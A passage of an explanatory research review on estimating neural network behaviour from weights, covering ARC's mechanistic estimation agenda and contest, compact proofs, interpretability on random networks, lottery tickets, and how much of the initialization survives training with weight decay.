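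The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, it must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the estimator tries 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^n until it had a structural reason to think that the other inputs also produce 1. The difference matters for a network that behaves well in every test but badly in an untested situation.

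### Deep networks and the 2026 contest

Depth is the main weakness of cumulant propagation on random networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its mean squared error grows no faster than (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width, while sampling error does not grow with depth. If so, going from 4 layers to 32 at width 256 would multiply the error by up to 8³ = 512 for K = 3.

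ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invited others to find a better method. Contestants wrote programs that received the weights of random ReLU networks and estimated the average activity of the final layer within a fixed budget of operations. AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning contests, ran this one with ARC and allowed any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

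AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, tended to be variations of sampling. For Phase 2, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This lowered the ratio of depth to width, L/n, from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues beat sampling. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, with winners due on 15 November.

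*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey of the methods that contestants published, reports that the advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method was also unstable. An error in a neuron's estimated mean passes to the next layer at nearly full size, so small errors accumulate over the 32 layers.

Calculations from the weights still helped when combined with sampling. One team used a quick calculation to identify neurons that were almost always off or almost always on, handled those directly, and used its samples for the rest. But the top-ranked contestants had not published their methods, so the survey may have missed the best ideas. ARC considers it an open problem whether any method that doesn't use sampling can match it when depth grows in proportion to width.

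### A random first layer with a trained second layer

Training creates a different problem. The simplest trained case that ARC has studied keeps the first layer at its random starting weights and trains only the second. This is a simple lazy model, because the hidden neurons respond to the same features throughout training. Before a final nonlinearity, the network computes

f(x) = Σ_j v_j σ(w_j·x),

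where the w_j are random and training sets the v_j. ARC wants estimates that are accurate for any v, on average over the random first layer.

Estimates based on low-order cumulants can fail here because training can set v so that higher-order cumulants are the largest. Suppose training has made f close to the product of four inputs, x1x2x3x4, which a wide enough ReLU layer can represent. The product has mean 0 and variance 1. If the final nonlinearity is also a ReLU, an estimate that treats f as normal gives an average output of 0.399. The true average is lower, 0.203, because the product is close to 0 on most inputs and very large on a few.

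An estimate that tracks only means and covariances would do even worse, because it would miss nearly all of f's variance. When two hidden neurons have weight vectors of length 1 with correlation ρ, the covariance of their outputs is

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

The covariance version of the algorithm keeps only the first term. For ρ = 0.1, the ρ⁴ term is almost 40,000 times smaller than the first, and dropping it doesn't matter if v is random. But for the network to compute a product of four inputs, training has to set v so that the contributions of the first two terms cancel across all the pairs of neurons, while those of the ρ⁴ term add up. Almost all the variance of f then comes from the ρ⁴ term, which the estimate omits. Tracking more cumulants would help with this network, but the same problem would occur with a product of more inputs.

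ARC solves this by writing f as a polynomial in the inputs, with a table of coefficients for each degree. In the example, the coefficient of x1x2x3x4 is essentially the only large one. The estimator receives these tables as its explanation. If the hidden layer is wide enough for the required accuracy, all the necessary tables fit in about as much space as the list of trained weights.

ARC believes it can learn the tables in parallel with training. This is plausible because each coefficient is a weighted sum of the v_j, with weights that depend only on the fixed first layer, so the analyst can update the coefficients whenever a training step changes v. The finished weights determine the same tables, so watching the training adds no information in this case, but it could save a lot of computation. With 100 inputs, the degree-4 table alone has about 4.4 million distinct coefficients, and each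 is a sum over every hidden neuron.

An estimator must still compute an average output from the tables, which involves an infinite sum over combinations of them. In November 2025, ARC could approximate this sum by brute force only if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input. It was working on a faster method, which might still be slower than sampling in practice.

The main obstacle in this model is the trained weights rather than the random first layer. Effects that would be negligible in a random network can add up because of the trained weights.

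### Trained weights as a draw from a structured distribution

When training changes every layer, calculations from the weights have had less success. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests on trained transformers with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token highest, when the true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. A method that used the activity in the model's final hidden layer did better than naive sampling, but the most accurate methods were forms of sampling that concentrated on inputs likely to produce the token.

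Even tiny networks are hard to analyze this way. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling without using it on most of the larger networks in *AlgZoo*, such as one with 432 parameters. Wu and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate a random one, using their estimates in place of sampled losses. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights.

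ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the larger project to a proof by induction. The result for random networks is part of the base case, and the inductive step would be a way to update the explanation after each training step. In one proposal, the explanation would describe a structured probability distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have been drawn.

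A simple example is the matrix W0 + θuvᵀ, where W0 is random noise and θuvᵀ is one learned pattern. Its explanation would list u, v and θ and describe W0 as independent normal noise. The estimator could then follow the pattern exactly and treat the noise as it does in an untrained network. Yang and Hu's theory of very wide networks provides this kind of distribution for feature learning, because the trained neurons in those networks behave like a large random sample. Nobody yet knows how to find a suitable distribution for ordinary networks.

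The proposal separates structure from randomness by how compactly each can be described. A string of random digits has no description shorter than itself, but the phrase "random digits" captures everything important about it. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the agenda, applies this idea to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights. That description is very short, but computing the weights from it means repeating the whole training run. The researcher suggests a good explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

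ARC itself raised an objection to the structured-distribution proposal. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a network stores a string s in its weights, and its first layers compute a one-way function g(s) that controls what the rest of the network does. The value g(s) might be structured, such as a long row of zeros, while s looks random. No efficient analysis would find anything unusual about the weights, so the analyst would describe them as noise and get the network's behaviour wrong. ARC suggests that the explanation may need to compress the output of the one-way function instead of the weights, but does not say how an analyst would know where in the network to look.

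Gradient descent would also have trouble building such a network. To give g(s) a useful value, it would have to reverse g to find a suitable s. Training could more easily leave s at its random starting value and adapt the later layers to the resulting g(s), but then g(s) would have no special structure to miss. The objection is therefore more serious for a principle meant to cover every possible network than for one limited to networks that ordinary training produces.

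Obfuscation poses a similar problem, since it could in principle make a finished network's weights useless to any efficient analyst. This is one reason ARC plans to record structure as training adds it. The plan is far from complete. *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a useful explanation.

### Proofs and the cost of noise

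A correct proof guarantees its conclusion, whereas an estimate can be wrong without warning. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. They trained models from 151 random seeds and compared 102 proof strategies by proof length and by how close each bound came to the true accuracy.

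There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. The simplest proof is to run the model on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy, but it takes a lot of computation and doesn't show how the model works. A shorter proof can use the fact that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. This requires checking from the weights that both effects are strong enough to outweigh everything else in the model.

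Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, while a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter ones. To shorten a proof, they replaced a weight matrix with a simpler approximation, such as a few strong patterns, and bounded the effect of the remainder. The remainders had no usable structure. When the model runs, the errors from different remainders mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. Gross and colleagues identified the compounding of these errors as a key challenge for extending the approach.

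Random matrices illustrate how quickly such bounds can loosen. If ten independent n × n matrices have entries with variance 1/n, multiplying a typical vector by all ten leaves its length about the same. Each matrix can stretch some vector by a factor of 2, so a proof that bounds them one at a time has to allow for a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Together, the ten can stretch a vector by at most a factor of about 5.3, because the vector that one matrix stretches most usually doesn't end up pointing in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. A proof could establish the smaller figure by multiplying the matrices first, but that takes more computation and isn't possible when there are nonlinearities between the layers.

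Noise that hardly affects a network's behaviour can still make a short proof about it fail. The proof's bound is the same whether the noise came from initialization or from training, so the failure of a short proof is weak evidence that the randomness contains hidden structure. An estimator based on the assumption that the errors are independent would predict that they cancel, and in these models that would usually be right.

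Later proofs dealt with some harder networks. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers trained to add numbers and keep the remainder after division. They showed that the ReLU neurons in these models approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. This large set of neurons might have looked disorganized, but its simple collective description let the researchers bound the error of the whole layer without checking every combination of inputs.

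Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) examined networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. Their explanation of how these networks work led to a proof that was about three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the others, the explanation may have been incomplete or the bounds on the unexplained part may have been too loose, and the proofs can't show which.

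### Interpretability tools on untrained transformers

Most interpretability research is a search for parts of a network that people can understand, and uses neither complete estimates nor proofs. This raises the question of whether the same tools would also find such parts in a network that has learned nothing.

A sparse autoencoder, a popular tool of this kind, is a second network that learns to express a model's internal activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers then look at which texts activate each pattern. To do this at scale, they have a language model describe the pattern from some examples, then test whether the description predicts which other texts will activate it.

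In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia language models after replacing their trained weights with random ones. In many settings, the patterns from the random models scored about as well for interpretability as those from the trained models. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activity of both kinds of model with broadly similar accuracy on standard measures.

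The text can produce this result even in an untrained model. A random transformer still gives each token its own vector, and its random layers tend to map similar inputs to similar activity. An autoencoder can therefore find a pattern that responds to one word, and a language model can easily describe it. The description is accurate, but it is about the text rather than anything the model has learned.

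An earlier experiment found a clearer difference between trained and random models. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a one-layer transformer with random weights. Many of the patterns it found responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The trained transformer had a richer set of patterns that they could interpret. The two results are compatible if simple single-token patterns, which are common in both kinds of model, count fully toward the average scores.

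To show that a tool has found learned structure, researchers therefore need to compare its results with those from a random network. If a tool scored 0.80 on a trained network and 0.75 on a random one, most of the score would reflect the text and the architecture. If a trained network still contains much of its initialization, an interpretable pattern in it could also come from those leftover random weights.

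## Experiments that reset, replace or freeze random weights

Researchers replace every weight in a model with random numbers to test their analysis tools, and replace a single layer to test whether the other layers depend on the particular random numbers that training started from.

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) saved a network's starting weights, trained the network, and then replaced one layer's weights without any further training. They did this in two ways. Re-initialization returns the layer to its own starting weights, while re-randomization gives it fresh random weights from the same distribution. Both remove everything the layer learned, but only re-initialization restores the random weights that were there when the other layers began training.

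### A layer's own starting weights and fresh ones

The simplest network tested had three hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Replacing any one layer's weights with fresh random ones reduced the network's accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing. Resetting the first layer to its own starting weights also seriously reduced accuracy, but resetting any other layer this way had little effect.

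*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) repeated the experiment on 100 networks with five hidden layers of 512 neurons each. These networks averaged 96.8% accuracy before any change.

| Layer changed | Accuracy with its own starting weights | Accuracy with fresh random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 90.5% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 94.9% | 10.3% |
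| 4 | 95.4% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 9.8% |
| 6 (output) | 89.9% | 10.0% |

A rough calculation shows why resetting a layer to its initial weights does less damage than replacing them with fresh random ones. In a wide feature-learning layer, the initial weights W0 and the learned change ΔW contribute about equally to each neuron's input. Resetting the layer removes ΔW's contribution, which leaves a correlation of about 1/√2, or 0.71, between the neuron's new input and its trained input. With fresh weights the correlation is zero. The next layer combines hundreds of neurons, so it can still use a distorted version of the activity it was trained on, but not unrelated activity.

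Two further results from Mason-Williams and colleagues fit this account. They counted how often changing the layer switched a neuron between active and inactive. The more often this happened, the lower the accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.78. They also gave the fresh weights the same signs as the layer's own starting weights, which recovered some of the lost accuracy. Because their starting weights came from a uniform distribution, matching the signs alone produces a correlation of 0.75 with the original starting values.

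The other layers have therefore adapted to particular random numbers, and other random numbers can't replace them. Yet these numbers carry no information about the data. A statistic computed from the layer alone couldn't reveal this dependence, because the original and replacement weights come from the same distribution. Mason-Williams and colleagues confirmed this for several spectral measures that other researchers use to judge how well a layer is trained.

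Kilian's masks also have to match, but their owner keeps them secret, while the matching parts of a network are all in its published weights. Part of the dependence also comes only from the order of the neurons. An exact copy of the trained layer with its neurons reordered would fail too, because each weight in the next layer applies to the output of a particular neuron.

A layer may have learned something even if resetting it does little harm to the network's performance. In a lazy network, every layer's ΔW adds to the learned change in the output, so resetting one layer removes only its share. Thamm and colleagues' lazy network lost eight percentage points of accuracy when they reset one layer to its initial weights. In the MNIST network, Zhang and colleagues found no obvious link between how far a layer had moved during training and how much resetting it hurt performance. Resets did less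 harm in wider networks and more harm in networks trained on the harder CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a large network trained on an easy task relies on only a few critical layers.

That conclusion needs care, because layers that can be reset one at a time with little harm often can't be reset together. In a network with five hidden layers of 256 neurons, resetting every layer after the first to its starting weights ruined the accuracy. Resetting alternate layers did much less harm. If each reset multiplies the correlation by 0.71, five in a row reduce it to 0.18. A trained layer between two reset ones may restore some of the lost signal, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

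### Networks with a path around each layer

Each block in a residual network, or ResNet, computes a correction to the activity it receives from the previous block. A skip connection carries that activity past the block's computation, and the correction is added to it. Zhang and colleagues reset one block at a time, leaving out the first block of each stage because its skip connection also changes the shape of the activity. They then trained new networks with all the eligible blocks frozen at their starting weights, and others without those blocks. The table gives error rates on test images.

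| Task and network | Fully trained | One block reset (average) | Blocks frozen throughout training | Blocks removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | 8.53% | 8.87% | 9.21% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet152 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 34.74% | 38.54% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 32.78% | 33.84% | 36.03% | 41.50% |
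| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 31.74% | 32.42% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

Blocks that could be reset to their own starting weights without much harm could also be given fresh random ones, unlike the layers of the MNIST network. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the skip connection dominates in these blocks, so later layers receive nearly the same input whatever the block adds.

Resetting all the eligible blocks of a trained ResNet152 at once failed, but resetting a carefully chosen half or so worked much better. Freezing the same blocks from the beginning of training reduced accuracy far less, because the rest of the network could adapt to them. On CIFAR-10, the frozen blocks seem to have contributed almost nothing, since the deeper networks did equally well without them. On ImageNet, removing the blocks from ResNet152 raised the error by almost six percentage points compared with freezing them, so that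 network was using its random blocks. ResNet50, however, did better without them.

Pythia, a transformer language model, also has skip connections, and its developers published its starting weights, so the same comparison is possible. Mason-Williams and colleagues changed one matrix at a time in the billion-parameter version and measured how often it correctly predicted the next token in Wikipedia text. The intact model was right 47.7% of the time.

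| Type of matrix changed | Accuracy with its own starting weights | Accuracy with fresh random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention query, key and value | 42.2% | 41.6% |
| Attention output | 42.7% | 42.4% |
| First feed-forward matrix | 33.3% | 32.2% |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 41.1% | 41.0% |

In every row, the difference between the two conditions is smaller than the standard error, though Mason-Williams and colleagues call it meaningful. Replacing a matrix's trained weights clearly harms the model, and restoring its own starting weights is hardly better than using any other random numbers. The skip connections may explain this, or training may have moved the matrices so far that the other layers adapted to the trained versions and no longer fit the starting ones.

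If a published model's starting weights aren't available, researchers can't reset its trained weights to those values, but they can replace them with fresh random ones. In GPT-2 Large, replacing one attention or feed-forward matrix this way lowered average accuracy from 43.9% to between 41.8% and 43.6%, depending on the type of matrix. Replacing the matrix that represents the tokens' positions, which has no skip connection around it, lowered accuracy to 8.9%. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) replaced the feed-forward part of one GPT-2 layer at a time and found that the first layer was by far the most sensitive.

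The Pythia result favours the noise hypothesis, but only indirectly, because replacing a whole matrix discards the learned change ΔW along with the starting weights W0. A more direct test would keep ΔW and add it to new random starting weights. The leftover randomness in that matrix would be interchangeable noise if the model still worked, while a failure would mean that ΔW depends on the original W0.

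### Selecting weights instead of changing them

Some networks never change their random weights at all. Training only decides which of them to keep, so that each weight becomes

w = m × w0, with m equal to 0 or 1.

The list of all the m's is called a mask. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) began by making masks from ordinary training runs. They trained a network, noted which weights ended up large, returned those to their starting values and deleted the rest. With no further training, the resulting network correctly classified nearly 40% of MNIST digits. Keeping only the large weights whose sign had not changed during training raised this to about 80%.

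They did better by training the mask directly while keeping the weights frozen. This gave 95.3% accuracy, which rose to 97.8% when they scaled up the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. Ordinary training gave 97.7%. On CIFAR-10, their deepest network reached 76.3% with a mask and 78.3% with trained weights.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended the method to ImageNet. Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives every weight a score and runs the network with only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. It then raises the scores of weights, including those switched off, whose contribution would push the next neuron's input in the direction that lowers the loss. In a large random network, Wide ResNet-50, it found a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and equally accurate.

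The same approach works to some extent for transformers. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) made all the layers of a translation model by applying different masks to one layer of random weights. With pretrained embeddings, the model reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one benchmark and 92% of a larger one's score on another.

### What the proofs put in the mask

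These successes led researchers to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, which states that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well even if its weights are never trained. Ramanujan and colleagues argued informally that any given subnetwork is very unlikely to perform well, but a network with N weights has 2^N subnetworks, so a wide enough network almost certainly contains a good one.

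Malach and colleagues gave the first proof in 2020. It required a random network polynomially larger than the target, and later proofs reduced this to a logarithmic factor, as *LotteryCodec* (2025) recounts. For a target ReLU network of width n and depth l, the proof by Pensia and colleagues requires a random network twice as deep and wider by a factor of about log(nl), as *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes.

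The later proofs build each target weight from several random ones. Suppose the target weight is 0.30 and the random numbers are −0.62, 0.17, 0.81, −0.45 and 0.94. Keeping −0.62 and 0.94 gives 0.32. Every additional random number doubles the number of possible selections, so the error shrinks exponentially as the list grows. In the network, the random numbers are the strengths of paths through an extra middle layer, and the mask keeps the paths whose strengths add up to about the target weight.

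*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to attention and to transformers without normalization layers. An attention layer multiplies its query and key matrices together with no nonlinearity between them, so these two random matrices can serve as the two random layers the proof requires. The same holds for the value and output matrices. The network requires larger matrices but no additional layers.

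It is tempting to read these theorems as saying that the random network already knows how to do the task. Counting the information in the mask gives a different answer. For a target matrix with d1 inputs and d2 outputs and an allowed error of ε, the earlier result that Otsuka and colleagues build on requires a middle layer of width

n ≥ C d1 log(2 d1 d2 / ε),

where C is an unspecified constant. With C = 1, a thousand inputs, a thousand outputs and an error of 0.01, n is about 19,000. The mask then covers 38 million random weights, which is 38 bits for each of the million target weights. Simply writing down the target weights in standard 32-bit format would take less space.

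The mask therefore determines which function the subnetwork computes from the random weights. The theorems hold for any target of a given size, so the same random network contains both an accurate classifier and one that gets every answer wrong. *LotteryCodec* compresses an image by searching a random network for a subnetwork that reproduces it. The mask helps store the image, which the random weights did not depict before the search.

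A mask that performs well must exist, but it isn't necessarily easy to find. *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats existence as settled and efficient search as the open problem. Methods such as edge-popup use training data to search for a mask, so the mask still has to be learned.

### A shorter description that isn't clearer

Zhou and colleagues point out that a mask and a seed are enough to reconstruct the network. Their MNIST network had about 266,000 weights, which take up roughly a megabyte in 32-bit format. The mask takes up 33 kilobytes and the seed a few bytes.

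The mask would be harder to interpret than the weights. Suppose a task requires some weights to be positive and others negative, and each random weight is equally likely to have either sign. A simple mask keeps the weights that have the required sign and deletes the rest. Each entry in the mask is then 1 with probability ½, whichever sign the task requires there. The required signs can therefore be recovered from the mask and the random weights together, but neither alone contains any information about them.

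This is how a one-time pad works, an unbreakable cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length. It is a rare case in which random starting weights would conceal what a network had learned, but only from someone who has the mask without the weights. Running the network requires both, and an analyst who has both can remove the encryption by multiplying them together.

The remaining network has many missing connections, and even there much of the randomness doesn't matter. Zhou and colleagues replaced every starting weight with a constant of the same sign. Accuracy on MNIST rose from 79.3% to 86.3% with their best masks from ordinary training, and from 97.8% to 98.0% with the best trained masks. The sizes of the random weights were unnecessary, so an analyst could describe each connection as positive, negative or absent. This list is simpler than the original weights, but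 it still has an entry for every connection and doesn't explain what the connections do together.

Ramanujan and colleagues note that their masks also depend on the random weights they select from. As in the MNIST experiments, training could have started from any random draw, but the resulting mask fits only the draw it was trained on.

Training only the biases is a coarser kind of selection. A bias is a constant added to a neuron's input, and a sufficiently negative one keeps a ReLU neuron's output at zero for every input of limited size. Biases can therefore switch off unwanted neurons in a random layer and shift the point at which the others become active. The earlier example, with 100 inputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, would have 10,000 biases to train, about 1% of the number of weights.

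### Random transformers with trained embeddings

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze all the intermediate layers of a transformer at their starting weights. They trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens and their positions into vectors, and the output layer, which turns the final vector into a prediction. The models had two layers and faced four tasks:

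- adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 199;
- finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in a sequence;
- adding two ten-digit numbers;
- deciding whether a string of parentheses is balanced.

| Task | Share of parameters trained at width 1,024 | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainder | 0.8% | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
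| Finding a value | 2.4% | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 0.4% | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Parentheses | 0.4% | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

These are median accuracies on new examples over ten random restarts. The wide networks succeeded consistently with different seeds, so their success doesn't depend on a lucky draw of the random layers. Zhong and Andreas conclude that a random transformer can already perform such tasks and only needs a suitable encoding of the inputs and outputs.

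A network with frozen random intermediate layers can depend heavily on how its inputs are encoded. With only the output layer trained, the network reached 0.4% accuracy on new examples of modular addition, no better than guessing, so it could not simply read the answer from the features the random layers produced. Training the input embeddings as well changed the activity throughout the network, although the weights in the intermediate layers stayed fixed. A network can therefore develop new internal representations while most of its layers are frozen, so frozen weights don't imply lazy training.

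The random layers supply general operations, such as comparing tokens and combining them nonlinearly, and the embeddings determine what those operations compute. This division is clearer when the task is to store facts. Zhong and Andreas trained smaller models to memorize arbitrary associations between numbers, which random layers can't already contain. The fully trained model learned 80.5% of them, while the model with frozen layers learned 4.5%. Even per trained parameter, the model with frozen layers stored only about a seventh as much.

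For addition with remainder, the small trained part is also easier to understand than the whole network. The learned embeddings place the numbers around a circle, as they do in fully trained networks, and further measurements suggested that the network adds numbers by adding angles. Ten directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 42% in the fully trained network. An analyst could therefore recognize the method from the embeddings and the network's activity, but not from the frozen matrices alone, which are the same whatever the task. Zhong and Andreas warn that inspecting weight matrices without running the network on realistic data may therefore have fundamental limits.

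A complete explanation would also have to show how the random layers add the angles. Because nearly any seed works at this width, the typical properties of wide random layers may be enough to explain how they do this, without an account of each weight. Wu and colleagues describe untrained networks statistically in this way. Here, though, the learned embeddings might make unusual properties of the random layers matter, as a trained second layer can.

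Frozen layers are much less effective on harder tasks. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 with about 10 million trained parameters did about as well as a fully trained one of width 32 with 0.7 million. The random transformer's sentences were mostly grammatical but often made little sense. When Zhong and Andreas trained random transformers to imitate other small transformers, the error rose sharply once the target was more than about 12 dimensions wide. They suggest that embeddings can select only computations that fit into a few dimensions of the random network's activity.

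More recent work relies even more on the input. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a transformer with entirely random weights estimate a function by averaging its known values at similar points. In *Progressive Cramming* (2026), researchers compressed text into learned input vectors from which a language model could reproduce it. The intact 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 reproduced 335 tokens on average. It still reproduced 148 when they replaced its transformer layers with random ones, but only 33 when they randomized its output layer instead. Reproducing a compressed text is therefore weak evidence that a language model's intermediate layers have learned anything.

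## How much of the starting weights survives training

Resetting a matrix to its starting weights shows whether other layers depend on those weights, but not how much of them is left in the trained matrix. If training used weight decay, the learning rates and decay setting are enough to calculate how much the decay has shrunk the starting weights' direct contribution, without the seed or the trained weights.

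### The initialization coefficient

Most developers of language models use AdamW, a version of Adam that handles weight decay separately from the gradient. At each step it shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay setting, then subtracts the learning rate times a rescaled gradient. With η_t for the learning rate at step t, λ for the weight decay setting and g_t for the rescaled gradient,

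W(t) = (1 − η_t λ) W(t−1) − η_t g_t.

Applying the rule twice gives

W(2) = (1 − η_2 λ)(1 − η_1 λ) W0 − (1 − η_2 λ) η_1 g_1 − η_2 g_2.

Each further step multiplies everything already in the weights by one more factor. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, write the result after T steps as

W(T) = c W0 − Σ_t c_t η_t g_t.

Here c is the product of the factors (1 − η_t λ) over all T steps, and c_t is the product over only the steps after step t. The number c is the initialization coefficient. It depends on nothing but the learning rates and the weight decay, so it is the same for every seed and every dataset. Since each factor is very close to 1,

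c ≈ exp(−λ × average learning rate × number of steps).

Suppose the learning rate falls steadily from 0.0003 to 0.00003, averaging 0.000165, and the weight decay is 0.1. An average step then shrinks the weights by 0.00165%. At that rate, half of the starting contribution is gone after about 42,000 steps. After 500,000 steps, the fraction remaining, c, is exp(−8.25), or about 0.03%, so a starting weight of 0.02 contributes about 0.000005 to the final weight.

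Weight decay also changes how much of W0 someone with the seed should subtract from the trained weights W. In this example, almost none of W0 remains in W, so computing ΔW = W − W0 would add a nearly complete negative copy of the starting noise. The right amount to subtract is cW0, where c is the fraction of W0 that remains in W.

### Coefficients for published training runs

Bordt and colleagues plotted how the contributions from different stages of training fade in three language models. In a GPT-3-style model with 124 million parameters, the contribution of the starting weights was still clearly above zero at the end. In OLMo-7B, the contributions from the first 40% of training had shrunk to practically nothing. The same was true of the first 10% in Llama 3 405B, assuming a weight decay of 0.1. The starting weights have been shrinking for longer than any update, so their coefficient is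 also practically zero in both larger models.

*Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail about its language models to calculate the coefficient directly. The weight decay is 0.1, and the learning rate rises to a peak of 0.002 over the first tenth of training and then falls linearly to zero, so it averages 0.001. The last column of the table is a new calculation from these settings, not a result from the paper.

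| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Steps | Starting weights remaining (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 610 million | 2 | 1,176 | 89% |
| 610 million | 20 | 11,752 | 31% |
| 610 million | 80 | 47,008 | 0.9% |
| 610 million | 200 | 117,520 | 0.0008% |
| 1.7 billion | 20 | 33,220 | 3.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 80 | 132,880 | 0.0002% |

These figures apply to the matrices between wide layers, because the models use µP, which can give other layers different learning rates. Twenty tokens per parameter is roughly the amount of data that gives the best model for a fixed amount of computation. Developers often train for much longer, because a small model trained on more data is cheaper to run than a larger one. OLMo-7B, for example, was trained on about 350 tokens per parameter.

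Tuning the weight decay to the length of the run would narrow the range of results in the table. AdamW in effect averages its updates over roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found that the best window, as a fraction of the run, is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens per parameter, and is about the whole run at one token per parameter. With a learning-rate schedule of the same shape as in the table, following this rule would leave about 60% of the starting weights at one token per parameter, 11% at 20 and 0.09% at 200. For the 610-million-parameter model, this is less than the fixed weight decay leaves at 20 tokens per parameter, but about a hundred times as much at 200.

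A small weight decay can preserve much more of the starting weights. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained the *Pythia* models for 143,000 steps while the learning rate fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. With a peak of 0.0006, such a schedule would leave 62% of each starting weight under a weight decay of 0.01, but only 0.9% under 0.1. Someone reading individual weights in a network trained with the smaller decay would see mostly noise.

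For Pythia, whose starting weights are public, researchers can also estimate c directly from the trained weights. They multiply each trained weight by its starting value, add up the products and divide by the sum of the squared starting values. If the updates were unrelated to the starting weights and about as large, chance would typically shift the estimate by only about 0.001 in a matrix with a million entries. But updates can be related to the starting weights, and then the estimate of c is biased.

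### What the coefficient leaves out

Weight decay does not apply to every parameter. Bergsma and colleagues exempt the normalization layers, which keep activations at a steady scale, and so do Wang and Aitchison (2024) in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*. An exempt parameter's starting value keeps a coefficient of 1, but normalization layers usually start from fixed values, so little randomness survives there. Exempting the embeddings would matter more, because they start out random and hold a large share of a small model's parameters.

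The formula also requires the shrinking to be separate from the gradient step. Muon, a newer optimizer, can use the same kind of separate decay. In plain gradient descent, adding a penalty on large weights to the loss has the same effect as shrinking them, but this isn't true in the original Adam, which rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient. Without weight decay, c is 1 no matter how much the network has learned.

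If a normalization layer follows a matrix, multiplying the whole matrix by a positive number doesn't change the network's function. Halving W0 would therefore have no effect if training had added no updates. The starting weights matter less only when the updates grow relative to them, so the useful measure is the size of cW0 relative to the size of W. Even with a coefficient of 1, W0 could be a negligible share of W if the updates had made the weights 100 times larger.

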